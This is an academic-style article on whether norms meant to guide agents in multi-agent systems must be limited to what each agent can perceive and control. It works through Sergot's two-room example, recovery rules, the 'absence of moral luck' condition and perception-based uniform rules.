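# Whether norms for agents must be restricted to what the agents can perceive and control

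## What does it mean for a norm to guide an agent?

A norm is a standard that classes actions or states of affairs as required, permitted or forbidden. Speed limits, the terms of a lease and the access rules of a computer network are all norms. Singh, Arrott and colleagues (2013) found that the computer science work they described shared a loose notion of norms as standards of correct behaviour, including commitments, obligations and prohibitions. The agent is whoever or whatever the norm addresses, which may be a person, a robot or a device as simple as a thermostat.

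*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes norms as soft constraints because agents can break them. Unlike a locked door, a "no entry" sign still lets people walk in, and when they do, somebody has to notice and decide how to respond.

Some norms forbid an outcome that the agent cannot detect, foresee or prevent. It is unclear whether such a norm can guide what the agent does or can only be used to judge it afterwards. Marek Sergot (2008) holds that norms meant to guide an agent in a multi-agent system, where several agents act independently in a shared environment, must be restricted to what that agent can perceive and do. He takes this position in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems*, a chapter that builds on earlier work with Robert Craven. Moral philosophers, lawyers and economists have debated closely related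 claims.

### Evaluating and guiding

A norm *guides* an agent when the agent can use it to choose what to do, and it *evaluates* when somebody can use it to judge what the agent did. The rule "buy a share only if its price will be higher in a year" evaluates but does not guide. A year from now, anyone can use it to sort today's purchases into good and bad, but no investor can use it today to decide what to buy.

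Ordinary talk of norms covers both uses. Boella and colleagues adopt a dictionary definition on which a norm serves to "guide, control, or regulate" behaviour. They also cite the sociologist Gibbs, who in 1965 identified several elements in what people call norms: a shared evaluation of how people ought to behave, a shared expectation of how they will behave, and reactions such as sanctions. A community could evaluate purchases by the share rule, and even fine the losers, without any investor being able to follow the rule.

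Väyrynen (2006), in *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, distinguishes two aims that a theory of right action can have. One is to explain why right acts are right. The other is to help people find those acts, which requires the theory to name features that a conscientious person can readily recognise before acting. A theory can achieve the first aim without the second. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is a familiar example. People make mistakes when they try to calculate total well-being, so utilitarians since Mill have recommended following ordinary moral precepts as a more reliable way to come close to maximising it. Väyrynen accepts this as indirect guidance, in which the theory sets the standard and people use the precepts to decide what to do.

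Väyrynen sets three conditions for adequate guidance. First, following the theory must reliably lead to the acts it counts as right. Second, the agent must perform them because she accepts the theory, and for the reasons it gives, so fear of punishment is not moral guidance even when it produces the right conduct. Third, the method must be available to her, meaning that she has the cognitive capacity to get the information and make the inferences it requires. A person who sincerely accepts a theory but has no such method ends up relying on whim, coin tosses or etiquette. When we judge whether a method is available, Väyrynen lets us ignore tiredness, prejudice and haste, but not the limits of the agent's capacities. By the same reasoning, a robot's lack of a camera would count against a norm that requires it to see, but a smeared lens would not.

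The demand about reasons is too strict for most norms outside morality. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine still uses the limit to choose her speed, and a thermostat has no reasons. Sergot distinguishes system norms, which express a designer's view of how a whole system should behave, from agent-specific norms, which are meant to guide a single agent. He leaves open how agent-specific norms are implemented. A programmer may build them into a simple device, or an agent may consult them while planning. Guidance in this wider sense requires only that the norm, together with what the agent observes, narrow the agent's choice of actions in a way that helps it comply.

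### Sensing, predicting and influencing

An outcome can lie beyond an agent in three ways, and each can occur without the others.

An agent *cannot sense* an outcome when its observations are the same whether the outcome obtains or not. For example, suppose a restaurant has a rule that no chicken may leave the kitchen with live salmonella in it. The cook cannot see, smell or taste the bacteria, but he knows that enough heat kills them, and he controls the oven. He can therefore predict and influence the outcome, so he can easily follow the rule.

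An agent *cannot predict* an outcome when it cannot tell beforehand what would follow from each of its possible actions. For example, two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, under the rule that they must not collide. Each sees the other clearly and can step left or right. Whichever way one goes, the other's step decides whether they collide. But neither knows which way the other will go, so they may still step into each other's way, even though both can see the other and influence the outcome.

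An agent *cannot influence* an outcome when all the actions open to it lead to the same result. For example, an office requires its staff to be at their desks by nine. At ten to nine, one of them is on a train stopped between stations, half an hour from the office. He sees the clock and sees that the train is not moving, so he can predict with near certainty that he will be late, but nothing he does now will change that.

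A better sensor might reassure the cook, but it would not help the man in the train, who already knows everything relevant. An earlier departure would have helped him, because influence depends on the time. At seven o'clock, when he was choosing between trains, he had some control over his arrival. What an agent can sense and predict also changes over time. Prediction comes in degrees too, since an agent that cannot say what will happen may still have a good idea of the odds.

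### States, actions, transitions and observations

An example from Sergot's technical report *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (2008) introduces the small vocabulary that computer scientists use to describe such situations. Two agents, *a* and *b*, stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts its end and the other does not, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks.

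A *state* is a complete description of the situation in the model at one moment, for example that the table is level and the vase is standing on it. An *action* is something one agent can do, here lifting its end of the table or keeping still. A *transition* is one step of the whole system from one state to the next. It includes what every agent does during that step and any events that aren't actions, such as the vase falling. There are four transitions from the opening state.

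| *a* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lifts | lifts | the table rises level, the vase stands |
| lifts | keeps still | the table tilts, the vase breaks |
| keeps still | lifts | the table tilts, the vase breaks |
| keeps still | keeps still | nothing changes |

In Sergot's report, a transition is a triple (*s*, *ε*, *s*′) consisting of the state before, a label recording everything that happens in between, and the state after. Agent *a*'s action determines only part of the label. Once *a* has decided to lift, two transitions remain possible, and agent *b* determines which one occurs.

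Sergot uses the example to ask who breaks the vase when only one agent lifts. It might be the one that lifted, the one that failed to lift, both together, or neither. He points out that an agent can bring about the breakage even if it cannot predict what the other will do or detect that there is a vase on the table, so an agent can have influence without either ability.

A norm can apply to any of these items. "The vase must be whole" classifies states, and "Nobody may lift while the other end is on the floor" classifies actions. Norms can also classify transitions. In *Normative Positions within Norm-regulated Transition System Situations*, Hjelmblom (2014) sorts transitions by whether a given condition holds before and after, begins to hold, ceases to hold, or holds neither before nor after. A norm against breaking vases forbids the step in which "the vase is whole" ceases to be true, but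 not a later step that begins and ends with a broken vase.

Hjelmblom assumes that one agent moves at a time and that each action has exactly one result, so forbidding a transition amounts to forbidding an action. In his example, if the norms forbid the house on Alice's estate to turn from white to black when she is the one acting, they forbid her to paint it black, and she can tell what to avoid. This no longer works when two agents lift at once, because the norm against breaking the vase forbids neither lifting nor keeping still as such. Hjelmblom notes that even in the simple setting, "there being a fence" and "erecting a fence" intuitively mean different things, although the same formalism represents both. A norm about there being a fence is an *outcome norm*, which requires or forbids a state of affairs, whoever or whatever brings it about.

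An agent has *partial observability* when its observations do not determine which state it is in. Suppose that *a* has a single sensor, which reports the height of its own end of the table. The reading is the same whether the table is bare or has a vase on it. If *a* is given the norm "lift if the table is bare, keep still if there is a vase on it", it can perform either action but cannot reliably follow the norm. Sergot's models contain states and transitions but no observations, because he deliberately makes no assumptions about what his agents can perceive. Examining the part of his claim that concerns perception requires adding observations to the models.

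### Four versions of the restriction

The dispute centres on one sentence in Sergot's opening chapter of *Engineering Societies in the Agents World VIII* (edited by Artikis, O'Hare and colleagues, 2008). It says that norms intended to guide an individual agent, "in order to be effective, or even meaningful", must be formulated in terms of what the agent can actually sense or perceive and the actions it can actually perform (the *restriction*). Sergot's reason is that an agent cannot predict how other agents will act. The restriction mentions perception and action rather than prediction, but the two fit together if an agent can follow a norm about its own actions, on conditions it can perceive, without predicting what others will do.

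The phrase "effective, or even meaningful" combines two different claims, and writers in other fields make two more that sound much the same. The office rule and the stationary train help distinguish these four claims.

*An unrestricted norm is meaningless as an instruction.* This claim must mean that the norm singles out nothing for the agent to do, since the man on the train understands the words "be at your desk by nine". At ten to nine the claim is true of him, because he will arrive late whether he reads, telephones or paces the carriage. At seven it was false, because the norm favoured taking the earlier train. Whether a norm is empty in this sense therefore depends on the agent, the moment and the options still open. The question matters most to logicians and computer scientists, because a program needs a definite action or set of actions to select from.

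*An unrestricted norm is ineffective.* This is the causal claim that putting the norm in force does not increase the behaviour its author wanted or reduce the harm its author wanted to prevent. The office rule might well be effective. Staff who know about it may leave home earlier, and there may be fewer late arrivals over a year, even though the rule helped no one on the day of the stoppage. Observation and experiment can settle whether a norm is effective, at least in principle. Economists who study incentives and legal scholars interested in deterrence debate this version of the claim.

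*An unrestricted norm creates no obligation.* Moral philosophers and specialists in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, argue about this claim. It is usually based on "ought implies can", the principle that an agent has an obligation to do something only if it is able to do it. Philosophers commonly trace this principle to Kant.

If the principle holds and "able" means able at that moment, the man in the train has no obligation at ten to nine to be at his desk by nine, though he may have failed to meet an earlier obligation by leaving home too late. The principle is disputed, but the wish for norms that guide does not depend on it. Väyrynen argues that considerations of autonomy and fairness explain the value of moral guidance better than "ought implies can" does. On the standard he examines, a theory that guides badly is worse, other things being roughly equal, but it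 may still be correct about which acts are right.

*It is unfair to blame anyone under an unrestricted norm.* This version concerns how others may treat the agent after a violation. The man's manager can record his late arrival as a breach of the rule and still think it unfair to blame him for it. Sergot's framework allows the same combination. He counts an agent as failing to comply even when other agents or the environment prevented compliance, but he warns in the chapter against inferring that such an agent acted wilfully or carelessly. If the claim about obligation is true, blame for a breach is hard to defend, because someone with no obligation has broken none. But unfair blame doesn't imply that there was no obligation, because a person can fail in an obligation and have an excellent excuse. Moral philosophers argue about such excuses, and lawyers argue about strict liability, under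 which a court can hold people liable for a harm without finding them at fault.

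## What does the example of the agents in two rooms show?

The standard example in this dispute has a left and a right room connected by one door. Two male agents, *m1* and *m2*, and one female agent, *f1*, move between the rooms. The norm is that a male and a female may never be alone together in a room, although this is physically possible. Craven and Sergot introduced the example in *Agent strands in the action language nC+* (2008), and Sergot developed it the same year in a chapter of a volume edited by Artikis and colleagues.

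Sergot kept the example small so that he could draw every state and step in one diagram. He argues that many real systems have the same structure. Their components act independently, each can be in various states, and the designer wants to rule out some combinations of states. The components need not be physical. In a virtual organisation, for instance, institutional rules determine which moves are possible, as the walls and door do here.

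### Eight states, four of them red

Each of the three agents is in one of two rooms, which gives eight possible states. Sergot labels states that comply with the norm green and states that violate it red.

| Left room | Right room | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| *m1*, *m2*, *f1* | empty | green |
| *m1*, *m2* | *f1* | green |
| *f1* | *m1*, *m2* | green |
| empty | *m1*, *m2*, *f1* | green |
| *m1*, *f1* | *m2* | red |
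| *m2*, *f1* | *m1* | red |
| *m1* | *m2*, *f1* | red |
| *m2* | *m1*, *f1* | red |

The colour depends only on whether the males are in the same room. If they are in different rooms, *f1* must be alone with one of them, so the state is red. If they are in the same room, *f1* is either with both of them or by itself, so the state is green.

The ban on such pairs is the system norm in this example. Sergot colours steps as well as states, and any step from a green state to a red one is red. Suppose only one agent fits through the door at a time. Each state then has four possible next steps, because either one of the three agents crosses or nobody does. From a green state, the two steps in which a male crosses are red.

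The colour of a step does not determine which agent was at fault. If all three agents are on the left and *m2* leaves, *m1* and *f1* are alone together. With a narrow door, it seems natural to blame *m2*. But if several agents can cross at once, Sergot finds it far from clear who is at fault. Perhaps *m2* should have stayed, or *m1* or *f1* should have followed, or all of them together are at fault, or none is. Sergot raised the same difficulty in the example of the table and the vase. He therefore adds agent-specific norms as a separate layer.

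### Why the agents cannot simply receive the system norm

The system norm, reworded slightly for each agent, would forbid the agent to act in such a way that a male and a female end up alone together. Sergot holds that such a norm would not be meaningful for an individual agent, because no agent can predict how the others will act. A room that is empty now may be occupied by the time the agent gets there.

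Suppose the door is wide enough for everyone, *m1* and *m2* are on the left, and *f1* is on the right. The next state is green if *m1* and *m2* both stay or both cross, and red if only one of them crosses. So *m1* can comply only by doing whatever *m2* does. Because they choose at the same moment, *m1* cannot use the norm to decide what to do, though the norm can still be used to evaluate its choice.

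This argument is weaker when the door is narrow, because an agent that crosses knows that nobody else is crossing and so can work out the next state from the current one. If all three agents are on the left, *m2* can tell that leaving would put *m1* alone with *f1*, and it could easily follow a norm against leaving. But *m2* cannot keep the state green by staying, because *m1* may leave instead.

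A designer could also forbid both males from crossing while the state is green. Each could obey without predicting anything, and a green state would stay green whatever *f1* did, but the males would never use the door. So Sergot's reason counts against giving an agent the system norm unchanged, but not against giving it a different norm that serves the same purpose and that it can follow.

### The recovery rule

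Sergot chooses agent-specific norms that leave the agents free in green states and apply only once something has gone wrong. Whenever a male and a female are alone together in any room, every male must move to the room on its left and every female to the room on its right. An agent with no room on that side must stay where it is. Sergot presents this as one of many possible rules and calls it imperfect.

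The rule applies to every agent, including agents in other rooms that may not be able to see the offending pair. Sergot therefore assumes that they have some way of finding out. He leaves the details open, but a klaxon might sound or every agent might receive a message. With such a signal, each agent has a condition it can perceive and an action it knows how to perform. It does not have to know who is in which room or guess what anyone else will do.

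The example depends largely on the alarm, since something has to monitor all the rooms and signal to the agents when a state is red. A designer who accepts the restriction can therefore satisfy it either by rewording the norm or by giving the agents better information.

If any number of agents can pass through the door together, the rule works well. For example, if *m1* and *f1* are on the left and *m2* is on the right when the alarm sounds, *m1* stays, *m2* goes left and *f1* goes right. The males are now together, so the state is green. Sergot expects the same in larger layouts if the number of rooms is finite, every room has a neighbour to its left or right, and an agent that keeps moving in one direction never returns to a room it has left. If everyone obeys, the males and females will eventually end up in separate rooms.

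The agents can mingle again afterwards. When the state is green, *m2* may walk out and leave *m1* alone with *f1*. All three agents have then complied with their own norms, but the step violates the system norm. The designer therefore needs the system norm as well as the recovery rule.

### When only one agent fits through the door

Suppose the door is narrow again and the agents start from the same state, with *m1* and *f1* on the left and *m2* on the right. When the alarm sounds, the rule requires *m1* to stay, *m2* to go left and *f1* to go right. Both *m2* and *f1* need the door, but only one of them can use it.

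| Who crosses | *m1* | *m2* | *f1* | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m2* | complies | complies | unavoidable violation | green (all three on the left) |
| *f1* | complies | unavoidable violation | complies | red (*m2* and *f1* on the right) |
| *m1* | avoidable violation | unavoidable violation | unavoidable violation | green (both males on the right) |
| nobody | complies | avoidable violation | avoidable violation | red (no change) |

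The three agents never all comply in the same step. Sergot sorts the violations by holding fixed what everyone else did and asking whether the agent could have complied by acting differently. If it could, the violation was avoidable, and he calls the agent's behaviour "sub-standard". Otherwise the violation was unavoidable. When *m2* crosses, *f1* cannot get through the door whatever it does, so its violation is unavoidable. The obstacle can also be something other than an agent, as in a version Sergot imagines where an agent cannot move left while it is raining.

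When nobody crosses, *m2* and *f1* both commit avoidable violations, because the door was free and each could have used it while the other stayed put. They could not both have used it, so "avoidable" applies to each agent separately, not to the two together.

These labels are useful for judging agents but not for guiding them. Whether *f1*'s failure to cross was avoidable depends on whether somebody else was crossing at the time, which *f1* may learn only when it reaches the door. Sergot's model records moves but not attempts, so it can't distinguish an agent that tried the door and found it blocked from one that never tried. To decide what to do, *f1* needs only the rule and the alarm, and both are reasons to head for the door.

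The system can also recover when agents violate their norms, and fail to recover when an agent complies. The state turns green when *m1* crosses, even though all three agents violate their norms, but it stays red when *f1* crosses and does exactly what the rule requires. An observer who judged the agents by the colour of the next state would praise *m1* and criticise *f1*.

The distinction between the two kinds of violation also affects what a designer can predict. To find out how the system behaves if everyone obeys, a designer might keep only the steps in which all three agents comply. The starting state then has no next step, because even standing still violates somebody's norm. The same is true of its mirror image, with *m2* and *f1* on the left and *m1* on the right.

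Sergot also tries a weaker assumption, that agents comply whenever they can. The designer then discards only the steps that contain an avoidable violation, which leaves two possible steps from the starting state. Either *m2* crosses and the state turns green at once, or *f1* crosses and joins *m2* on the right. In the second case the alarm is still sounding, but now only *m2* has to cross, since *m1* is already on the left and *f1* on the right. *m2* crosses next and the state turns green. The system recovers in at most two steps, even though one agent has to violate its norm along the way.

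### Doing without the alarm

Later in the chapter, Sergot changes the rule so that it applies only to a male and a female who are alone together, and agents in other rooms may do as they like. He thinks this version is arguably more realistic, because an agent only has to notice who is in the room with it and doesn't need a klaxon.

From the same starting state, *m1* must stay and *f1* must go right, while *m2* is free. All three can now comply together if *f1* crosses and the others stay. This leaves *m2* alone with *f1* on the right, so *m2* must go left and *f1* must stay. If *m2* goes, the state turns green. Sergot checked the whole system with a model checker, a program that tests a formula against every state and step, and found that the three agents could comply together from every state.

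One agent can still make it impossible for another to comply, without violating any norm itself. In the starting state, *m2* does this to *f1* if it goes left before *f1* reaches the door. The move also turns the state green at once, which *f1* would not have achieved by obeying. In this small system, limiting the rule to what each agent can see for itself therefore removes the direct clash between the norms of *m2* and *f1*, but it does not guarantee that each agent can comply.

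### Norms that agents sometimes cannot obey

The original recovery rule puts *m2* and *f1* in competition for one door, so it fails the test of "ought implies can". Sergot denies that a set of norms must pass this test to be well designed. His agents act independently, do not communicate and cannot predict one another, so he argues that a designer cannot practically foresee every combination of what the other agents and the environment might do and provide for each one, "even in examples as simple as this". Instead, the designer can realistically write norms that guide each agent without mentioning what the others might do, and accept that these norms will sometimes clash. Sergot allows that things might be different if the agents could communicate.

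The argument conflates two things a designer might want: that the agents can always all comply if they all try, and that each agent can comply whatever the others do.

In the two-room example, a designer could easily ensure that the agents can all comply. In every red state, exactly one male is on the right. Suppose the rule were that, when the alarm sounds, males go left and females stay where they are. Only one agent would then need the door, so no two agents would conflict, and after that one step both males would be on the left and the state would be green. The clash between *m2* and *f1* therefore came from Sergot's rule, which sends males and females in opposite directions. But the alternative rule doesn't generalise. If the system had only one male, and he and a female were in the left room, both would stay there forever, whereas Sergot's rule would separate them.

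Sergot's case is stronger on whether rules can ensure that each agent is able to comply whatever the others do. As long as the door admits only one agent at a time, an agent that must cross may find that another has got there first. Rules that every agent can always obey must therefore never require anyone to cross, so a designer who insists on guaranteed compliance cannot also require agents to turn a red state green.

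Sergot still keeps a weaker link between norms and ability. He says a well-designed set of norms should never leave an agent in a state where everything it could do violates its own norms, whatever the others do. Suppose *m1* had an additional norm never to remain in the left room. With *m1* and *f1* on the left and the alarm sounding, *m1* would violate the recovery rule by leaving and the additional norm by staying. Sergot regards this as a defect, and in the simplest case the designer can repair it by giving one norm priority. The case of *f1* at the narrow door is different, because *f1* can comply if *m2* happens to wait.

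Designers can do better if they control the agents' movements. Craven's *Policies, Norms and Actions* describes a version with four rooms in a square, one man, one woman and the same system norm. It adds policies, which, unlike norms, are enforced by a controller that refuses requests to move. Without policies, 28 transitions lead into red states. A first set of policies, which lets the man go almost anywhere, reduces the number only to 26.

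Craven then bars the man from any occupied room and makes the woman stay where she is when she is alone and the man is in neither of the rooms next to hers. The second policy prevents the two from entering the same room from opposite sides. The only remaining transitions into red states start from red states, and a further obligation on the pair to separate removes these too. A system that starts in a green state now stays in green states. But this solution needs a controller that knows where both people are and can stop them from moving, and Sergot's agents have no such controller.

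The example also shows that a norm can meet Sergot's restriction to what an agent can perceive and do even if the agent cannot comply with it on every occasion. This requires a generous reading of "the actions it can actually perform". *f1* can generally cross to the other room, but not while *m2* is in the doorway. A restriction to actions that are sure to succeed would rule out Sergot's own recovery rule.

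## When does compliance depend only on what the agent does?

Sergot's recovery rule shows that he does not require an agent to be able to comply every time. His weaker requirement about control is that if an agent does the same thing in two steps that begin in the same state, it complies with its norms in both or in neither. To state this exactly, he has to separate the agent's part in a step from everything else that happens in it.

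In his chapter in the volume edited by Artikis and colleagues, Sergot calls an agent's contribution to a transition the agent's *strand*. With *n* agents, the label of a transition might be a list with one entry for each agent and one for the environment, and an agent's strand is then its own entry. Labels can take other forms, as long as a function picks out each agent's contribution unambiguously. Sergot writes τₓ for agent *x*'s strand of the transition τ. A strand can include several things that *x* does at once, deliberately or not.

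Let green(x) be true of a transition when *x* complies with its own norms in it, and red(x) when *x* violates them. The *absence of moral luck* condition then holds if, for every agent *x* and all transitions τ and τ′:

> if τ and τ′ start from the same state and τₓ = τ′ₓ, then τ is green(x) if and only if τ′ is green(x).

In Sergot's example of the table and the vase, agent *a* has two strands, lifting and keeping still. Suppose *a*'s norm forbids any step in which the vase breaks. When *a* lifts, the vase stands if *b* lifts too and breaks if *b* keeps still. The same strand would then be green in one transition and red in another, so the norm fails the condition.

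There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to colour the four transitions green or red for *a*. Only four satisfy the condition, because the designer must choose one colour for lifting and one for keeping still. One permits both actions, two permit only one action, and the last forbids both, which leaves *a* no way to comply.

### The gun and moral luck

In Sergot's example, agent *x* fires a loaded gun at *y*. The shot may kill *y* or miss, or the gun may misfire. A system designer can colour the step red if *y* dies and green if *y* survives, because system norms need not satisfy the condition. But *x* does the same thing in each case, so *x*'s own norms must classify every firing from that state the same way. The designer can therefore either forbid all of these firings, including those that would have missed, or permit them all, including the fatal ones.

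This depends on how the designer describes what *x* does. If the label described *x*'s contribution as "kills *y*", a fatal shot and a miss would be different strands, and a norm against killing would meet the condition. The condition therefore restricts norms only if strands describe what an agent does and leave out the results.

The condition takes its name from a debate that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started in the 1970s. They used "moral luck" for cases in which a person's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control. Nagel pointed out that someone who shoots to kill is guilty of murder if the bullet hits, but only of attempted murder if a bird flies into its path. People judge and punish the two gunmen differently, although both did the same thing with the same intention.

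Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about it than any bystander, and Williams thought we would have doubts about him if he didn't. Nagel considered judging people only for what they control, and found that this leaves very little to judge, since luck also shapes people's circumstances and characters.

Sergot doesn't take a side in this debate. He presents his condition as a practical minimum requirement for norms meant to guide an agent, and denies that it is a general principle of morality or ethics. Someone who agrees with Nagel that we blame the successful gunman more can still accept the condition. The gunman cannot use the flight of a bird to decide whether to shoot, so a norm meant to guide him has to be about shooting.

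Kulicki, Trypuz and Sergot (2020), in *Who is obliged when many are involved?*, are less cautious. They introduce the same condition as an assumption about moral responsibility, and say that the moral value of an agent's action depends only on the type of action. This is a claim about evaluation, so the cases of the gunman and the lorry driver count against it in a way that they do not count against Sergot's practical version. Kulicki et al. refer readers to an alternative by Broersen (2014), who gives a logical analysis of luck itself and is interested in agents who behave immorally but are lucky, because nature or other agents affect the outcome.

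### Applying the condition to the rooms

Suppose *m1*, *m2* and *f1* are all in the left room, and only one agent fits through the door. If *m1* stays, there are three possible transitions: *m2* leaves, *f1* leaves, or nobody does. Only the first leads to a red state, with *m1* and *f1* alone together. If *m1*'s norm depended on the colour of the next state, staying would violate it in the first transition but not in the other two. The designer must therefore either permit *m1* to stay or forbid it, whatever the others do.

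Now suppose *m2* has a norm not to leave the other two alone together. With a narrow door, *m2* crosses in only one transition from this state, and that transition leaves *m1* and *f1* alone. Crossing is always red for *m2* and staying is always green, so the norm satisfies the condition even though it refers to where other agents end up.

With a wide door, the other agents can cross at the same moment. *m2*'s leaving then occurs in four transitions.

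| *m1* | *f1* | Where they end up | Next state | Does *m2* violate the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | *m1* and *f1* on the left, *m2* on the right | red | yes |
| follows | stays | *f1* on the left, *m1* and *m2* on the right | green | no |
| stays | follows | *m1* on the left, *m2* and *f1* on the right | red | no |
| follows | follows | all three on the right | green | no |

*m2* does the same thing in all four cases but violates the ban in only one, so the ban fails the condition. The ban's wording and *m2*'s abilities have not changed. A designer therefore has to examine what the other agents can do, as well as the text of the norm, to find out whether the norm meets the control requirement.

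The designer can repair the ban by forbidding *m2* to leave whenever all three agents are in one room. This version passes with either door, but with a wide door it also forbids *m2* to leave in the harmless case where *m1* goes too.

Sergot's recovery rule also passes the condition, partly because his labels record moves rather than attempts. When *f1* should go right and does not move, its strand is the same whether or not it tried the door, and the step is red for *f1* either way. If the labels recorded attempts, a blocked attempt and a successful one would have the same strand. A rule that *f1* must get through the door would then fail the condition, while a rule that *f1* must try would pass.

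Even when Sergot's "absence of moral luck" condition holds, *f1* can thus violate its norm because another agent happened to reach the door first. Philosophers who follow Nagel distinguish luck in how an action turns out from luck in the circumstances an agent faces. Sergot's condition excludes luck in how a given strand turns out, but not luck in which strands are open to the agent.

### Three operators and the kinds of violation

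Sergot's chapter in the volume of Artikis and colleagues introduces three operators that express these comparisons as formulas. Let φ be any property of transitions, such as being green for *x*. Applying an operator to φ gives a formula that is true at a transition τ if φ holds for every transition in a certain group, all of which start from the same state as τ. The operators differ in which actions these transitions must share with τ.

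| Operator | *x*'s action | Other agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| [x] | same as in τ | may differ |
| [\x] | may differ | same as in τ |
| [alt] | may differ | may differ |

[x]φ is true when *x*'s action guarantees φ whatever anyone else does. [\x]φ is true when the other agents' actions, taken together, guarantee φ whatever *x* does. If [alt]φ is true in a state, every transition from that state satisfies φ.

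The operator [x] obeys the same logical laws as a standard knowledge operator. In the logic of knowledge, an agent knows φ if φ holds in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Similarly, [x]φ requires φ to hold in every transition compatible with what agent *x* does. The model contains no observations, so this similarity does not mean that *x* knows what its action guarantees.

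With this notation, the absence of moral luck condition becomes a pair of formulas that must be true at every transition:

> green(x) → [x]green(x)
>
> red(x) → [x]red(x)

Sergot can also restate his two kinds of violation exactly and add a third:

- A transition is *unavoidably red* for *x* if [\x]red(x) is true.
- It is *sub-standard*, or avoidable, for *x* if red(x) is true and [\x]red(x) is false.
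- It is *degenerately red* for *x* if [alt]red(x) is true. From that state *x* violates its norms in every transition, whatever anyone does.

Degenerately red violations are an extreme form of unavoidable violations. *m1*'s violation is degenerate when one of its norms requires it to stay in the left room and another requires it to leave, but *f1*'s violation is not degenerate when *m2* blocks the narrow door.

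The definition of sub-standard behaviour relies on the absence of moral luck. Suppose *x*'s norms broke this condition by making fatal shots red and misses green. A fatal shot would then count as sub-standard because *x* could have complied by firing in exactly the same way and missing. Sergot therefore says that the notion of sub-standard behaviour is not meaningful without the condition.

Sergot also wants the definition to allow for obstacles in the environment, such as rain, but it doesn't always do so. It works if rain is already falling in the starting state. But the operator [\x] keeps only the other agents' actions the same, not events in the environment. If rain may or may not start during the step, an agent stopped by it would count as sub-standard, because in another transition from the same state the others act alike, no rain falls and the agent moves. A designer could fix this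 by requiring the environment's part of the label to stay the same too.

Whether *f1*'s failure to cross is sub-standard or unavoidable depends on what the others do. A norm requiring *f1* to avoid sub-standard behaviour would therefore fail the absence of moral luck condition, but the norm requiring *f1* to go right satisfies it.

An agent's sole responsibility for a red transition does not satisfy the condition, although Sergot claims that it does. An agent *x* is solely responsible when [x] holds of the transition's being red and [\x] does not. Sergot's own model-checker output contains a counterexample. When *m1* and *f1* are on the left, *m2* is on the right and nobody moves, *f1* is solely responsible for the red transition. But *f1* also stands still in the two transitions where *m1* or *m2* crosses, and there it is not solely responsible.

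### Control without perception

Because the condition compares only transitions from the same state, an action can be a violation in one state and permitted in another. Kulicki and colleagues use this to work out who has to help when several people could. Their example is based on a Polish case in which a print shop owner refused to print a poster for an LGBT organisation. In their model, a client has a right to a poster and can ask either of two printers. Either printer may refuse, but if both do, the resulting state is red.

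Suppose the first printer has refused and the client asks the second. If the second printer agrees, the transition is green, and green for every agent. If the second printer refuses, the transition is red. The client and the first printer have acted exactly as they did in the green transition, so they still comply, by the "absence of moral luck" condition. Kulicki and colleagues also assume that every red transition is red for at least one agent. That agent must be the second printer, who therefore violated a norm by refusing and was obliged to print the poster.

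If the client had asked the printers in the opposite order, the obligation would have fallen on the other printer. Kulicki and colleagues anticipate the objection that an obligation should not depend on a somewhat random sequence of choices. The condition does not rule out this dependence, because the order of asking affects which state a printer is in but not what follows from its action in that state.

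The last printer controls whether the poster is printed, but can use the norm only if it knows that the other has refused, and the printers in the model have no record of refusals. An institution can supply such a record, as in the paper's parallel example of Polish abortion rules. As the paper describes them, these rules allow a doctor to refuse to perform a lawful abortion on grounds of conscience, but require the doctor to record the refusal in the patient's notes, so that doctors asked later can see who has already refused.

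In the two-room example, *m2* has a similar difficulty with the ban on leaving the other two alone. The ban satisfies the condition when the door is narrow. But suppose *m2* knows only that it is in the left room. The others could then be arranged in four ways. If both are with *m2*, leaving violates the ban. If *m1* is on the right, the state is already red, and *m2* would turn it green by leaving, wherever *f1* is. *m2* can stay or leave, but it cannot tell whether leaving would violate the ban or turn a red state green.

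With a wide door, *m2* may see exactly where everyone is and still be unable to tell whether *m1* will follow it out. Conversely, a guarantee about the door does not help an agent that cannot see who is in the room. A norm can therefore meet the control requirement without the perception requirement, or vice versa.

Sergot considers the property that *x* brings it about that a transition is red, meaning that *x*'s action guarantees a red transition and some other transition from the same state would have been green. Whether *x* does this depends only on its own action, so the property satisfies the absence of moral luck condition. But Sergot doubts that it could serve as a norm for *x*, because a single agent probably cannot sense whether a transition is red for the system as a whole.

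## How does limited perception narrow what can be prescribed?

Sergot's "absence of moral luck" condition compares steps that start from the same state. A condition that accounts for perception must compare different states, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart cannot adjust its behaviour to the difference.

Observations are easy to add to Sergot's models. For each agent *x* and state *s*, let obsₓ(*s*) be everything that *x* observes in *s*, including what it remembers. Two states *look the same* to *x* if obsₓ gives the same result for both. The natural condition on *x*'s norms, which I will call the *perception condition*, is that for all transitions τ from *s* and τ′ from *s*′:

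> if obsₓ(s) = obsₓ(s′) and τₓ = τ′ₓ, then τ is green(x) if and only if τ′ is green(x).

If two states look the same to an agent, its norms must classify the same action the same way in both. Any norm that meets this condition also meets Sergot's, since every state looks the same as itself.

A norm can meet Sergot's condition and still fail the perception condition. When the door is narrow, the ban on *m2* leaving the other two alone together does so if *m2* observes only which room it is in. Sergot's recovery rule meets the perception condition, because what it requires of an agent depends only on the agent's room and whether the alarm is sounding.

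The condition also depends on what counts as the same action. If "pressing the safe button" were a single action, a norm requiring it would meet the condition even when the agent didn't know which button was safe. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, avoid this problem by assuming that agents always know which actions they can perform. Someone who doesn't know whether the power is back on still knows that she can flip the light switch, but not whether she can turn on the light. So in their models, only flipping the switch is an action.

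### Uniform rules

A *uniform rule* prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent can carry out only uniform rules, because it can base its actions only on what it observes.

Game theorists build this limit into their definition of a strategy. They group the points in a game that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*, and a strategy must choose one action for each set. A poker player can decide to fold on a weak hand, but not to fold whenever the opponent's hidden cards are better. Computer scientists impose the same requirement in imperfect-information versions of alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for stating what agents can achieve whatever others do.

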